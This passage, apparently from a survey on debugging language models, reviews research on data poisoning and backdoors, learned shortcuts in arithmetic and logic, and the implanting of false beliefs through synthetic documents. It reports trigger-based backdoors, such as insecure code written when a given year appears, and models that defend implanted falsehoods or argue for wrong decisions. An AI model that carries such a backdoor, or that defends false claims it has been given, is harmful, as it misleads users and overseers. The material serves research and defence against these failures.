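The damage approximately followed a power law, Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, with a non-integer exponent *a*. The exponent determines how much cleaning the data helps. Removing nine tenths of the poison cuts the damage to a hundredth if *a* is 2, to a tenth if *a* is 1, and only to about a third if *a* is 0.5.

A simple argument predicts an exponent of 2. A fully trained clean model sits at a minimum of its loss. A small share of bad data moves the best weights by a distance proportional to ε. Near a minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the damage should be proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent must be a whole number whenever the loss depends smoothly enough on ε.

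To explain other exponents, they analysed a simple regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The chance that an example's size exceeds *t* falls as *t*^−*q*, and the learner caps the influence of any one example at a level τ. A low cap discards useful information from the rare examples, while a high cap lets the poisoned examples do more harm. The best cap is a compromise, and the damage that remains depends on how much clean data there is:

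- With plenty of clean examples for every feature, the damage is of the order of (τ^−(*q*−1) + ετ)². The best cap makes it proportional to ε^(2−2/*q*).
- With only a few clean examples per feature, a single poisoned one can outweigh them. The damage is then of the order of τ^−*q* + ετ², and the best cap makes it proportional to ε^(*q*/(*q*+2)).

For *q* = 2, the exponents are 1 and 0.5. Small amounts of poison therefore do more harm where clean examples are scarce, which is consistent with the obscure-fact example above. The mathematics is exact for the regression model, but applying it to language models requires assumptions about how they train, and Halder and colleagues present this application as a hypothesis.

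Junk text can also reduce how much useful information a network stores. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on synthetic biographies and measured how much biographical information each could store per parameter. They then made seven eighths of the training data junk but still showed each biography 100 times, so training took eight times as long. The models stored much less of the useful information when the junk resembled random facts, even though none of it contradicted the biographies. Longer training recovered part of the loss. Labelling the useful text with its source helped more, because the models learned to favour sources rich in knowledge. With that label, 300 exposures to each biography gave the same capacity as 100 exposures without any junk.

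Short social media posts are a more realistic kind of junk. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot" (2025)* reports an experiment in which existing models were further pretrained on either junk posts from Twitter/X or control posts from the same site, then tested on four kinds of cognitive ability. The junk caused a decline that persisted after several attempts to repair it. Under one of the study's definitions of junk, the models also scored higher on undesirable personality traits. The posts did not have to be malicious or related to the tests, so checking a corpus only for false statements would not prevent this damage.

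### Larger and smaller networks

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison of model sizes. The researchers fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were harmful. Depending on the set, the harmful examples taught models to comply with dangerous requests, express hostility towards a politician, or write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. The researchers scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score the model had before fine-tuning.

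Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster. After five passes through the data, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.15 higher on dangerous requests and 0.09 higher on political hostility. The trend for insecure code was similar but not statistically significant. In the Gemma 2 family, however, the larger versions were less affected. This may be because the two-billion-parameter version was unusually vulnerable, rather than because the larger ones were unusually robust.

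*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) came to the opposite conclusion, based on three Llama models fine-tuned to classify emotions. The backdoor worked reliably with 3% poisoned data in the seven-billion-parameter model, but needed 5% at 13 billion and 10% at 30 billion. The measurements were erratic, however, so they are weak evidence that size protects a model. In the largest model, the success rate fell from 97% to 50% when the poisoned share rose from 3% to 5%. With 1% poisoned data, the attack succeeded more often in the two larger models (70% and 51%) than in the smallest (28%).

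| Study | Parameters | What the bad data taught | Training stage | Effect of larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaria and colleagues | 0.27–4 billion | Contradictory answers | Fine-tuning | More affected |
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5–72 billion | Harmful or biased answers | Fine-tuning | Mostly more affected |
| Huang and colleagues | 7–30 billion | A backdoor in a classifier | Fine-tuning | Needed more data for reliable success |
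| Souly and colleagues | 0.6–13 billion | Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining | No clear difference |
| Halder and colleagues | 0.135–1.3 billion | Gibberish or a change of language | Pretraining | Damage rose more steeply with the share |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different behaviours. To contradict a correct answer reliably, a model has to be able to identify it. In Scaria and colleagues' study, larger models followed the counterfactual pattern more closely, and the SmolLM2 family, which was the least capable, had the most trouble learning it. Phi-4 Mini, the most accurate model at the start, lost the most accuracy. This is partly because a model that starts at 97% has more to lose than one that starts at 42%, but starting accuracy cannot explain why larger models followed the pattern more closely.

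Ability had the opposite effect when models had to write a correct answer with its words in reverse order. Accuracy in the Qwen2.5 family rose from 19.6% at half a billion parameters to 51.2% at three billion. Larger Qwen models thus looked more exposed to one kind of corruption and more robust to the other. The pattern was less regular in other families, and the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model did worse on reversed words than the 270-million one.

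The training stage also matters because it affects whether larger models see more clean data. Developers usually pretrain larger models on more text, but they can fine-tune models of every size on the same examples. A fixed share of bad data therefore usually gives a larger model more bad documents in pretraining, but the same number in fine-tuning if the examples are the same. If Souly and colleagues had kept the poisoned share at 0.0035%, their 13-billion-parameter model would have received about 5,400 poisoned documents instead of 250. That design could make larger models look more vulnerable only because they had received more poisoned documents.

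This can't explain the trend that Bowen and colleagues found. A share of 1% meant 50 harmful examples for every model, so the larger models learned more from the same number. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models' ability to learn from few examples may offset the extra clean text in their pretraining, which would explain why the study found no difference between sizes.

The direction of the effect may even change with the dose. In Halder and colleagues' power law, both *C* and *a* were higher for larger models at the end of training. Two curves of this form cross at the share

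ε* = (*C*₁/*C*₂)^(1/(*a*₂ − *a*₁)),

where 1 stands for the smaller model and 2 for the larger. Above that share the larger model suffers more relative damage, and below it the smaller one does. Since the fitted values also drifted during training, two studies could disagree about size merely because they used different doses or stopped at different points. The crossing may lie outside the range in which the power law holds, though, so this remains a possibility to test.

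Small networks are probably more exposed to data that wastes capacity or contradicts itself at random. They have less room for facts, and only the largest of Krestnikov's four models clearly favoured the truth over random errors. But when fine-tuning data contains a consistent falsehood or bad habit, most of the evidence suggests that larger networks are more exposed. If a team fine-tunes a one-billion-parameter model on suspect data as a cheap test and finds nothing wrong, a larger model could still learn the falsehood or habit from the same data.

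## Wrong procedures: when the network has learned a faulty rule

A wrong fact affects a network's answer to one question, however it is worded, but a wrong procedure can make the network fail on inputs that appear nowhere in its training data, while it handles many others correctly. Its errors follow from the rule, so a debugger who works out the rule can predict them.

### A dropped carry

Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers but drops the carry from the units column. For 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5, then adds 4 and 3 to get 7, so it answers 75 instead of 85. For 42 + 36 it answers 78, which is right, because 2 + 6 produces no carry. Of the 100 possible pairs of unit digits, 55 add up to 9 or less, so the network gets 55% of random sums right, and its wrong answers are all 10 too low.

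The 55% alone reveals none of this, since a network that slips at random could have the same score. Grouping the errors by a property of the input can tell the two apart, but the choice of property matters:

| Sums grouped by | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Tens digit of the first number | 45% in every group |
| Units digit of the first number | Rises steadily from 0% (for 0) to 90% (for 9) |
| Total of the two units digits | 0% up to 9, 100% from 10 upwards |

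The second grouping suggests that the units column matters, and the third shows the rule. A poor test set can hide the rule completely. For example, if the people who wrote the test avoided carries to keep the sums easy, the network scores 100%.

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) sorts the addition errors of large commercial models by type, using 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Most errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number a few places relative to the other. In a close carry error, it carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together, these accounted for 87.9% of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

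The close carry errors, however, largely fit a model in which each close carry fails independently with probability *p*, so a sum with *n* of them comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.02 and *n* is 10, that is 82%. These errors don't come from a fixed rule, because a network with a faulty rule would fail on the same kind of column every time. Grouping errors shows where they occur, but it takes repeated tests within a group to tell whether the network is following a faulty rule or just failing occasionally.

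### Where faulty rules come from

Training cannot distinguish between two rules that agree on every training example. If no sum in the data has a carry, a network gets the same loss whether it drops carries or handles them correctly, and it may learn whichever rule is easier. *When Benchmarks Mislead (2026)*, a study of fake-news and sarcasm detectors, cites work by Geirhos and colleagues that describes this as a general failure of training in which models learn the easiest rule that predicts the labels. Such a rule is called a shortcut.

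The best-known shortcuts come from image recognition. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip-fracture detection model that relied on the type of scanner and another model that identified wolves by the snow behind them. Testing on held-back data from the same source does not catch a shortcut, just as it does not catch labelling errors shared by the training and test sets.

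Shortcuts also occur in tasks that seem to demand reasoning. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, used logic puzzles in which a model must decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. Puzzles with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true", so a model can do better than chance by counting rules. A classifier trained on puzzles generated by one method got 98.6% right on new puzzles from the same method, but only 75.0% on puzzles generated by another. On puzzles that needed a three-step proof, its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 60.2%.

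Training a model to write out whole proofs did not remove the problem. Accuracy exceeded 99.8% when the team instead trained the model to choose one proof step at a time and had a conventional program apply each step and update the puzzle. This held whichever puzzles they used for training and testing. The change probably helped because the number of rules is a poor guide to which rule to apply next.

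Contaminated data can also teach a wrong rule directly, as Krestnikov's false algebra did. The examples need not contain any false statements. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones, changing just over 70 of the 24,862 training reviews. Inserting the "negative" actor's name into positive test reviews then cut accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "positive" actor's name into negative ones cut it from 70% to 33%.

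When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the network misclassified every test review with a conflicting name. Accuracy on conflicting reviews still fell by four percentage points even when each name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews and a fifth of those belonged to the opposite class. As in a clean-label attack, a search for wrong labels would not find any.

A network can also fail to learn a procedure when its training examples are all correct. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained networks with 4.8 million parameters to multiply four-digit numbers from a million correct examples. The best of three networks trained with a space between digits got 89% of products entirely right, while the only network trained without spaces got 1%. They suggest that each space gives the network a position used only to compute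 the next digit. It is therefore worth checking how the problems are written before searching for false examples.

### Testing a candidate rule

Treating errors as the output of a faulty procedure comes from research on schoolchildren. In 1978, Brown and Burton's BUGGY project described pupils' mistakes as small changes to a correct procedure. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) extended this work by writing 101 documented misconceptions as computer programs. In one, a pupil borrows in a subtraction but forgets to reduce the next digit, so 408 − 384 comes out as 124 instead of 24. The software builds each problem digit by digit so that the pupil has to borrow, because otherwise the faulty and correct procedures would give the same answer.

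The same approach works for a network:

1. Form a candidate rule. Group the errors by properties of the input, and look at how each wrong answer differs from the right one.
2. Build inputs on which the candidate and the correct rule give different answers. Include inputs that separate the candidate from other faulty rules.
3. Write down the exact answer that each rule predicts, then run the network and compare.
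4. Find the internal quantity that the rule depends on, change it, and check whether the answer changes as the rule predicts.

In the carry example, a network that drops only the units carry and one that ignores every carry both answer 75 to 47 + 38. They give different answers to 47 + 85, where the correct answer is 132. Dropping the units carry gives 122, and ignoring both carries gives 22. Repeating the test can rule out random slips, because a network that drops half its carries at random would drop 20 in a row only about once in a million attempts.

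Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, carried out the first three steps on models with seven or eight billion parameters. A language model writes the hundreds digit of a sum before the tens and units, so it has to anticipate any carry. Their candidate rule was that the model looks only one column to the right. If the tens digits add up to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, there is one. If they add up to 9, the carry depends on the units column, and a model that doesn't look that far has to guess.

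They wrote 100 sums of each of five kinds and tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both process numbers one digit at a time:

| Kind of sum | Example | Does the tens column settle the hundreds digit? | First digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | Yes | Usually right |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 = 361 | Yes | Usually right |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | Yes | Usually right |
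| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 = 401 | No | Often wrong |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | No | Often wrong |

The last row is the most informative because its sums have no carry, so a general difficulty with carrying would not explain the errors. Llama 3, which processes three digits at a time, had the same weakness with six-digit numbers when the carry crossed from one group of three to the next.

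Their numerical prediction is less convincing. They calculate that a model following the rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the measured 94.6% to 98.0%. But this calculation treats all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. Nine is the most common total, produced by 10 of the 100 digit pairs, so a model that guesses whenever the total is nine should be right about 95% of the time. Three of the four measured scores are higher, which suggests that the models get at least some information from the units column.

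Using another language model for the first step is unreliable. Chen and colleagues showed nine models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, one mistake by an imaginary pupil and asked what the same pupil would answer to a differently worded problem. The models were right 40% of the time, although they solved 66% of such problems themselves. Seeing the pupil's working improved their predictions by 3 to 15 percentage points, so a debugger who tries this should include the network's intermediate steps if there are any.

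### Looking inside networks that do arithmetic

The fourth step requires some idea of how the network computes its answer. Arithmetic is a good place to study this, since researchers can check every answer and know which cases are hard. ("Locating the error inside the network" explains the two main tools, copying activations between runs and switching parts off.)

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analysed a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers. They found that its three attention heads deal with different columns. To compute the thousands digit, for instance, one head adds the two thousands digits, another checks whether the hundreds column produces a carry or adds up to exactly 9, and the third checks whether the tens column produces a carry. Switching off the head that adds the digits raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to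 3.7, while switching off either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

This design can follow a carry through one column that adds up to 9, but not through two. The analysis therefore predicted that the network would handle sums like 45 + 55 and fail on sums like 445 + 555, and experiments confirmed this. Such failures are easy to miss because only 1.35% of random five-digit sums require a carry to pass through two columns. The carry can start in any of three columns, each with a 45% chance of producing one, and the chance that the next two columns both add up to 9 is 1%.

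The network's exact wrong answers are harder to reconcile with this account. It implies that the network should answer 0001 for 555 + 446, where the correct answer is 1001. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that the network answers 0901, as it would if it looked only one column to the right. Yet that simpler rule would fail on about 17% of random sums, and the paper reports 99% accuracy for the network. The 2023 analysis found the right class of failures but may describe the mechanism incompletely.

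The researchers in the later study also removed the failures by using two or three layers instead of one and adding many long chains of carries to the training data. Of the 46 networks they trained for addition, subtraction or both, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. All 27 of these that could add shared the same basic circuit, a set of internal parts that together perform the task. In one five-digit adder, keeping only 48 of 152 parts preserved 94% of its accuracy, while keeping 48 random parts preserved none. Because the researchers changed both the depth and the data, we can't tell from the comparison with the one-layer network how much each change contributed.

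Other small networks also separate adding from carrying. Kruthoff (2024) studied two-layer networks in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* and found that the first layer mostly adds digits, while the second determines where a carry is needed and applies it. A fault in the second layer alone could produce the carry-dropping adder described above.

General-purpose models may not have a single rule to find. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, mainly the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. The researchers traced Llama 3's arithmetic to about 200 neurons in each of the later layers. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this neuron and many others that respond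 to different patterns together raise the probability of 158. Disabling the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the problems that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%.

This "bag of heuristics" explains the model's successes much better than its failures. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. They expected fewer relevant neurons for the wrong ones but found more. Those neurons promoted the correct answer only slightly less strongly, so the account does little to predict which problems the model will get wrong. They had also located the circuit using only problems that the model answered correctly.

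In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) show that this practice can mislead. They studied GPT-2 on sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to lunch, and Tom gave the bill to", where the right continuation is the name that appears only once. Four circuits, found by different methods, gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The circuits often gave the right answer where the model had made the error that a debugger would want to explain. When the researchers restored parts that one circuit had left out, its agreement with the model on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1% in new examples, with almost no loss elsewhere. A circuit is therefore useful for debugging only if it reproduces the network's wrong answers.

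Finding a quantity inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on activations during three-digit addition. The probes could decode both the answer the model was about to give and the correct sum, even when the two differed. They also predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model would be right, which makes them useful as error detectors. But if the model gives a wrong answer when the correct sum is present, reading the activations can't establish which number determines the output.

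Satariyan and colleagues tested this by intervening in their multiplication network, where the carry into each column appears in the activations as a point on a ring. For the thousands digit, they replaced the activations at one position with those from another problem where the column had the same total but a different carry. The digit changed by exactly the difference between the carries in 95% to 100% of cases. In three other columns, the change was only partial. The test doesn't show whether the replaced activations hold the carry itself or the column total with the carry already added.

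The network's remaining wrong answers were nearly always too high or too low by one. A carry that is off by one would produce these errors, but so would a small error in how the network represents digits, which it arranges in a circle from 0 to 9. Nobody has yet distinguished between these explanations.

### Whether explanation methods reveal unknown shortcuts

Circuit analysis takes a lot of work, so many developers rely on methods that produce an explanation automatically. A saliency map, for example, scores each pixel or word by its influence on the output. These maps have exposed shortcuts, such as identifying wolves by the snow behind them. Helping someone who doesn't already suspect a particular shortcut is a harder test.

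Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods by planting shortcuts in image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. Each flawed model learned to associate one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed that adding this feature to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. They then applied six methods: four kinds of saliency map, one method that measures a model's reliance on concepts named by the user, and one that ranks training examples by their influence.

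The saliency maps highlighted the tag when it was present, but they often did so for sound models too. On the dog images, the maps' similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for models that used the tag, and from 0.73 to 0.81 for models that didn't. On images without the planted feature, none of the three kinds of method reliably distinguished a flawed model from a sound one. The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it.

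They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
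| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Reliance on named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but only those who had both a warning and the concept method rejected the flawed model. Influential training examples lowered people's ratings of the sound model as much as their ratings of the flawed one.

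Evidence from text is a little more encouraging. Eshuijs and colleagues tested three methods on their film-review classifier: LIME, Integrated Gradients and a new method that traces the output of individual attention heads back to words. They used each method to score the planted actor's name and a random name in the same 1,000 reviews. LIME and the new method separated the two kinds of name better than Integrated Gradients did. The new method also needs only one run of the network per review, while LIME needs 3,000. Its scores can be misleading in other tasks, because a network that correctly uses the whole text may form its conclusion at the final full stop, which would then look like the most important token.

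The researchers then switched off the heads they had found to respond to the names. The average loss of accuracy from a conflicting name fell from 30 percentage points to 6, and accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than one point. But the comparison of methods began with a known list of planted names. A developer without that list would have to notice an unexpected name among the high-scoring words, in reviews that happened to contain it.

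According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), people still often discover shortcuts by chance or intuition, and finding them without hand-built test sets remains a goal for the field. Until that changes, the best protection is to test on data that someone else collected in a different way. *When Benchmarks Mislead* recommends using at least one such dataset and a check that holds suspicious surface features constant. In that paper, the feature was text length, which predicted the label in the training data but had nothing to do with whether the news was fake.

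## Why the model defends its errors, and what questioning it can show

Collecting a second dataset takes time, so people who doubt a model's answer usually start by asking it to explain itself or think again. The reply is weak evidence of whether the answer is true, because the model computes both from the same weights. Systematic questioning can still show how much a learned error affects the model's other answers and how persistent the error is when challenged.

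### Why a justification is not a check

When a model answers first and explains afterwards, the probability of the whole reply is

P(answer, explanation | question) = P(answer | question) × P(explanation | question, answer).

The second factor depends on what usually follows such an answer in text, and writers usually support the answers they state. Neither factor involves checking the answer against the world. If contaminated documents taught the model a wrong dose, they probably also taught it the reasons given for it. If the documents gave no reasons, the model can make some up. The model that called Texas smaller than California produced false areas to match, and the poisoned Qwen2.5 models in "Locating the error inside the network" also wrote false justifications.

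Asking the model to reason before it answers doesn't remove the problem. Reasoning can catch an arithmetic slip, but if the model learned a false premise as fact, it will probably reason from that premise.

Models can also argue for answers they didn't produce. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, had three large commercial models explain the decisions of a program that adjusts electricity generation. For each model, they picked 20 decisions that went in the wrong direction even though the program's own planner had a better option. The models wrote fluent justifications for 80% to 95% of them. The prompt implied that the decisions were right, so a neutral question might have produced fewer justifications. Someone debugging a model gives it a similar cue by asking "Why is that correct?"

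These arguments can mislead even a model that otherwise answers correctly. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on multiple-choice questions that it had answered correctly in all seven preliminary attempts. Without an added note, it got about 1% of them wrong. When a note before the question asserted a wrong answer and gave a persuasive false argument for it, the error rate rose to 67%.

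Looking for flaws in a model's explanation is not a reliable way to check its answer either, because a flawed explanation can come with a correct answer. In *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors for Complex Computational Phenotyping*, Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues (2025) had three models with 14 to 32 billion parameters classify hospital patients by the breathing support they had received. Reviewers found faulty reasoning in responses from all three models, including responses with the correct classification, though the reviewers often disagreed about which responses were faulty.

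A model can describe an error convincingly after someone points it out and still be bad at the task, so a good explanation doesn't show better judgement. In Lee's *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six large models matched three handwritten exam answers to their authors' ages and genders. With no information about the source, DeepSeek V4 got 23% of the matches right, below the 33% expected from guessing. Its average stated confidence was 88%. Once Lee revealed the authors, DeepSeek mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations of its choices. The study used only three exam answers, so it can't show how common this is.

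### Measuring belief depth

A model that repeats a falsehood when asked directly may have learned little more than the wording. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures "belief depth", which covers how far a model uses an implanted claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represent the claim like genuine knowledge. "Belief" here means a measured preference for one statement over a competing one, and does not assume that the model has a mind.

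They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. The claims had four levels of plausibility, based partly on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends:

| Level | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
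| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each claim, the researchers wrote a description of a world in which it was true, with background and consequences. They then compared three ways of implanting it:

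- **Prompting** leaves the weights alone. Another model wrote 20 system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Mechanistic editing** changes selected weights to link a subject to a new object. An edit might change the standard temperature for baking cakes from 350°F to 450°F. The researchers used a method called AlphaEdit and broke each description into single-sentence edits.
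- **Synthetic document finetuning** trains the model further on generated documents that treat the claim as true. The researchers used 40,000 articles, textbook passages and similar texts for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

The last method most closely resembles contamination with a systematic error. The documents did not have to look trustworthy for it to work. Replacing fictional people and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, made no clear difference. Even a notice at the top of every document saying its contents were false weakened only the egregious claims, so labeling a false document may do little to protect a model that trains on it.

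To test whether the false claims generalized, the researchers set tasks that depended on a claim without mentioning it. For the baking claim, they asked for smart-oven software, advice on safety in commercial kitchens and an estimate of bakeries' maintenance budgets. Another model classified each response as consistent with the false claim or with the truth. Prompting and training on synthetic documents both led the model to apply the claims in these tasks, except for many of the egregious ones. Mechanistic editing mostly failed to do so.

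When all 40,000 texts were paraphrases of one description, the model did about as well on direct questions as it did with varied documents, but it used the claim much less in indirect tasks. An error learned from one repeated template may therefore affect indirect tasks less than an error learned from many kinds of text, even if both produce the same answer to a direct question.

### Self-critique and debate

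In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed protections for abortion rights, with 59% against. Slocum and colleagues implanted in a model the claim that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, then challenged the model in three ways.

First, the researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The model trained on synthetic documents still said that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model said that it had failed. Across the 24 claims, this instruction had only a small effect on the models trained on documents but a large one on the prompted models.

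Next, the researchers showed the model a text containing the false result, said that a different model with false beliefs had written it, and asked what was wrong. The model trained on documents questioned a detail about the abortion ban that supposedly followed, but not the result itself.

Finally, a second language model argued against the claim for four turns. The model trained on documents praised its opponent's analysis but never withdrew the claim. It attributed the narrow win to high rural turnout and careful campaign messages, details from the description on which its training documents were based. Models trained this way often argued back and tried to persuade the challenger, while prompted models often gave in.

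However, the Kansas debate was not a very hard test. The challenger mostly argued that a victory that narrow could not have had legal effects so quickly, and it never cited the real result. The false story was coherent, since an amendment can pass by four percentage points, so the challenger gave the model no strong reason to abandon it.

Belief in egregiously false claims was more brittle. A model trained to believe in inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. Either question alone would have given a misleading picture of the model.

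Evidence changed answers more than argument did. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth, the models became much less likely to give the false answer. But the original model, which had no implanted claim, often adopted the falsehood when the search returned the false account. A model that changes its answer after reading a document may be following the document, so the change doesn't show that it had learned the truth beforehand.

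### Longer reasoning

The experiments on longer reasoning used a different model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, and only six claims: two egregious, two subtle and two about events before the cutoff. Slocum and colleagues told the model to think critically and look for contradictions. They varied the number of reasoning steps from 0 to 30, asked for increasingly rigorous analysis, told it to think for between five seconds and a working day, or fixed the number of tokens it had to use.

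None of these methods consistently weakened the claims. The tests stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model repeated itself beyond that point. In one example, its output included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still gave 450°F as the answer.

The model switched between the true and false accounts during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases in any domain. When it did switch, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. So more reasoning gives a model more chances to change its answer, but not necessarily in the right direction. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning may not reward models for questioning what they learned as fact, though future training could.

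### What truth probes detect

A truth probe predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Slocum and colleagues trained one on the 70-billion-parameter model, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then gave it pairs of statements, one matching the implanted claim and one matching the truth. They counted a claim as implanted when the probe classified the first statement as true and the second as false.

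The probe usually classified the claims as true, except for the most egregious ones. It did so whether the claims came from prompting or from synthetic documents, although the prompted models abandoned their claims under pressure. So when a probe classifies a statement as true, that doesn't show that the model would defend it.

A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the same model, and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained an adversarial probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to separate true statements from false ones, tested it on the remaining subject, and repeated this for each subject. The implanted truths made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising recent training on synthetic text.

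The adversarial probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. So the errors it could not distinguish from genuine knowledge were the plausible ones, which are also the hardest for a person to notice.

Detecting an implanted claim doesn't prove that the model represented it as false. The researchers analysed one such probe and found that it responded partly to signs of falsehood and hypothetical scenarios, but also to whether something seemed normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise unusually often, so the probe may have detected their style. It also needed many implanted claims with known labels, which someone investigating an unfamiliar model won't have.

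### What happens in smaller models

In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They tested the models with open questions, with a choice between the true and false answers, and with full accounts of both versions. Larger models adopted the claims as strongly as smaller ones on the open questions and more strongly on the other two tests. This agrees with most earlier evidence on consistent falsehoods in fine-tuning data.

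The comparison did not include debates or longer reasoning at every size, so it can't show whether small models defend their errors less. The researchers had also refined their method on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which may have given that model an advantage.

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) provides some evidence from 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, each trained on 10,000 synthetic documents about one false claim. In one test, a user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative sources contradicted it. The trained models kept their claims more often than models given the claims only in a prompt.

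They also looked for internal signs of doubt with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how activations in a middle layer would affect the final output and translates them into words. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words were prominent when a model processed a falsehood it had not learned, but not when it processed its own implanted claim. This is consistent with the result from the adversarial probe, because the probe can use any difference that separates the claims, whereas the lens only measures particular words.

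Training on a single claim also made the models worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, such as a fictional river. A debugger who has a clean version of the same model could test for this, although the experiment doesn't show that ordinary contamination has the same effect.

### What firmness and apologies show

Models defend falsehoods almost as firmly as truths when assigned a side. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models tried to persuade people of claims researchers had chosen. The models conceded in 8.0% of conversations when the claim was false and in one of 1,467 when it was true.

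Suppose half of all claims are false and a debugger sees a model behave like this. After a concession, the probability that the claim is false is

0.080 / (0.080 + 0.0007) ≈ 99%.

If the model stands firm, the probability is

0.920 / (0.920 + 0.9993) ≈ 48%.

A concession is strong evidence in this setting, while firmness barely changes the initial estimate of 50%. But the models had been told which side to take and probably had the correct information. A model that learned the falsehood from its training data may lack that information and therefore concede less often.

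Other models give up correct answers easily, which makes their concessions less useful. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) challenged four large models on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions by asking "Are you sure?" or saying "You are wrong!". Some models abandoned correct answers and others resisted, and their accuracy on the first attempt did not explain the difference. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, reports that more capable models resisted unanimous opposition more strongly, but that this resistance did not in itself mean they had good reason to hold their views.

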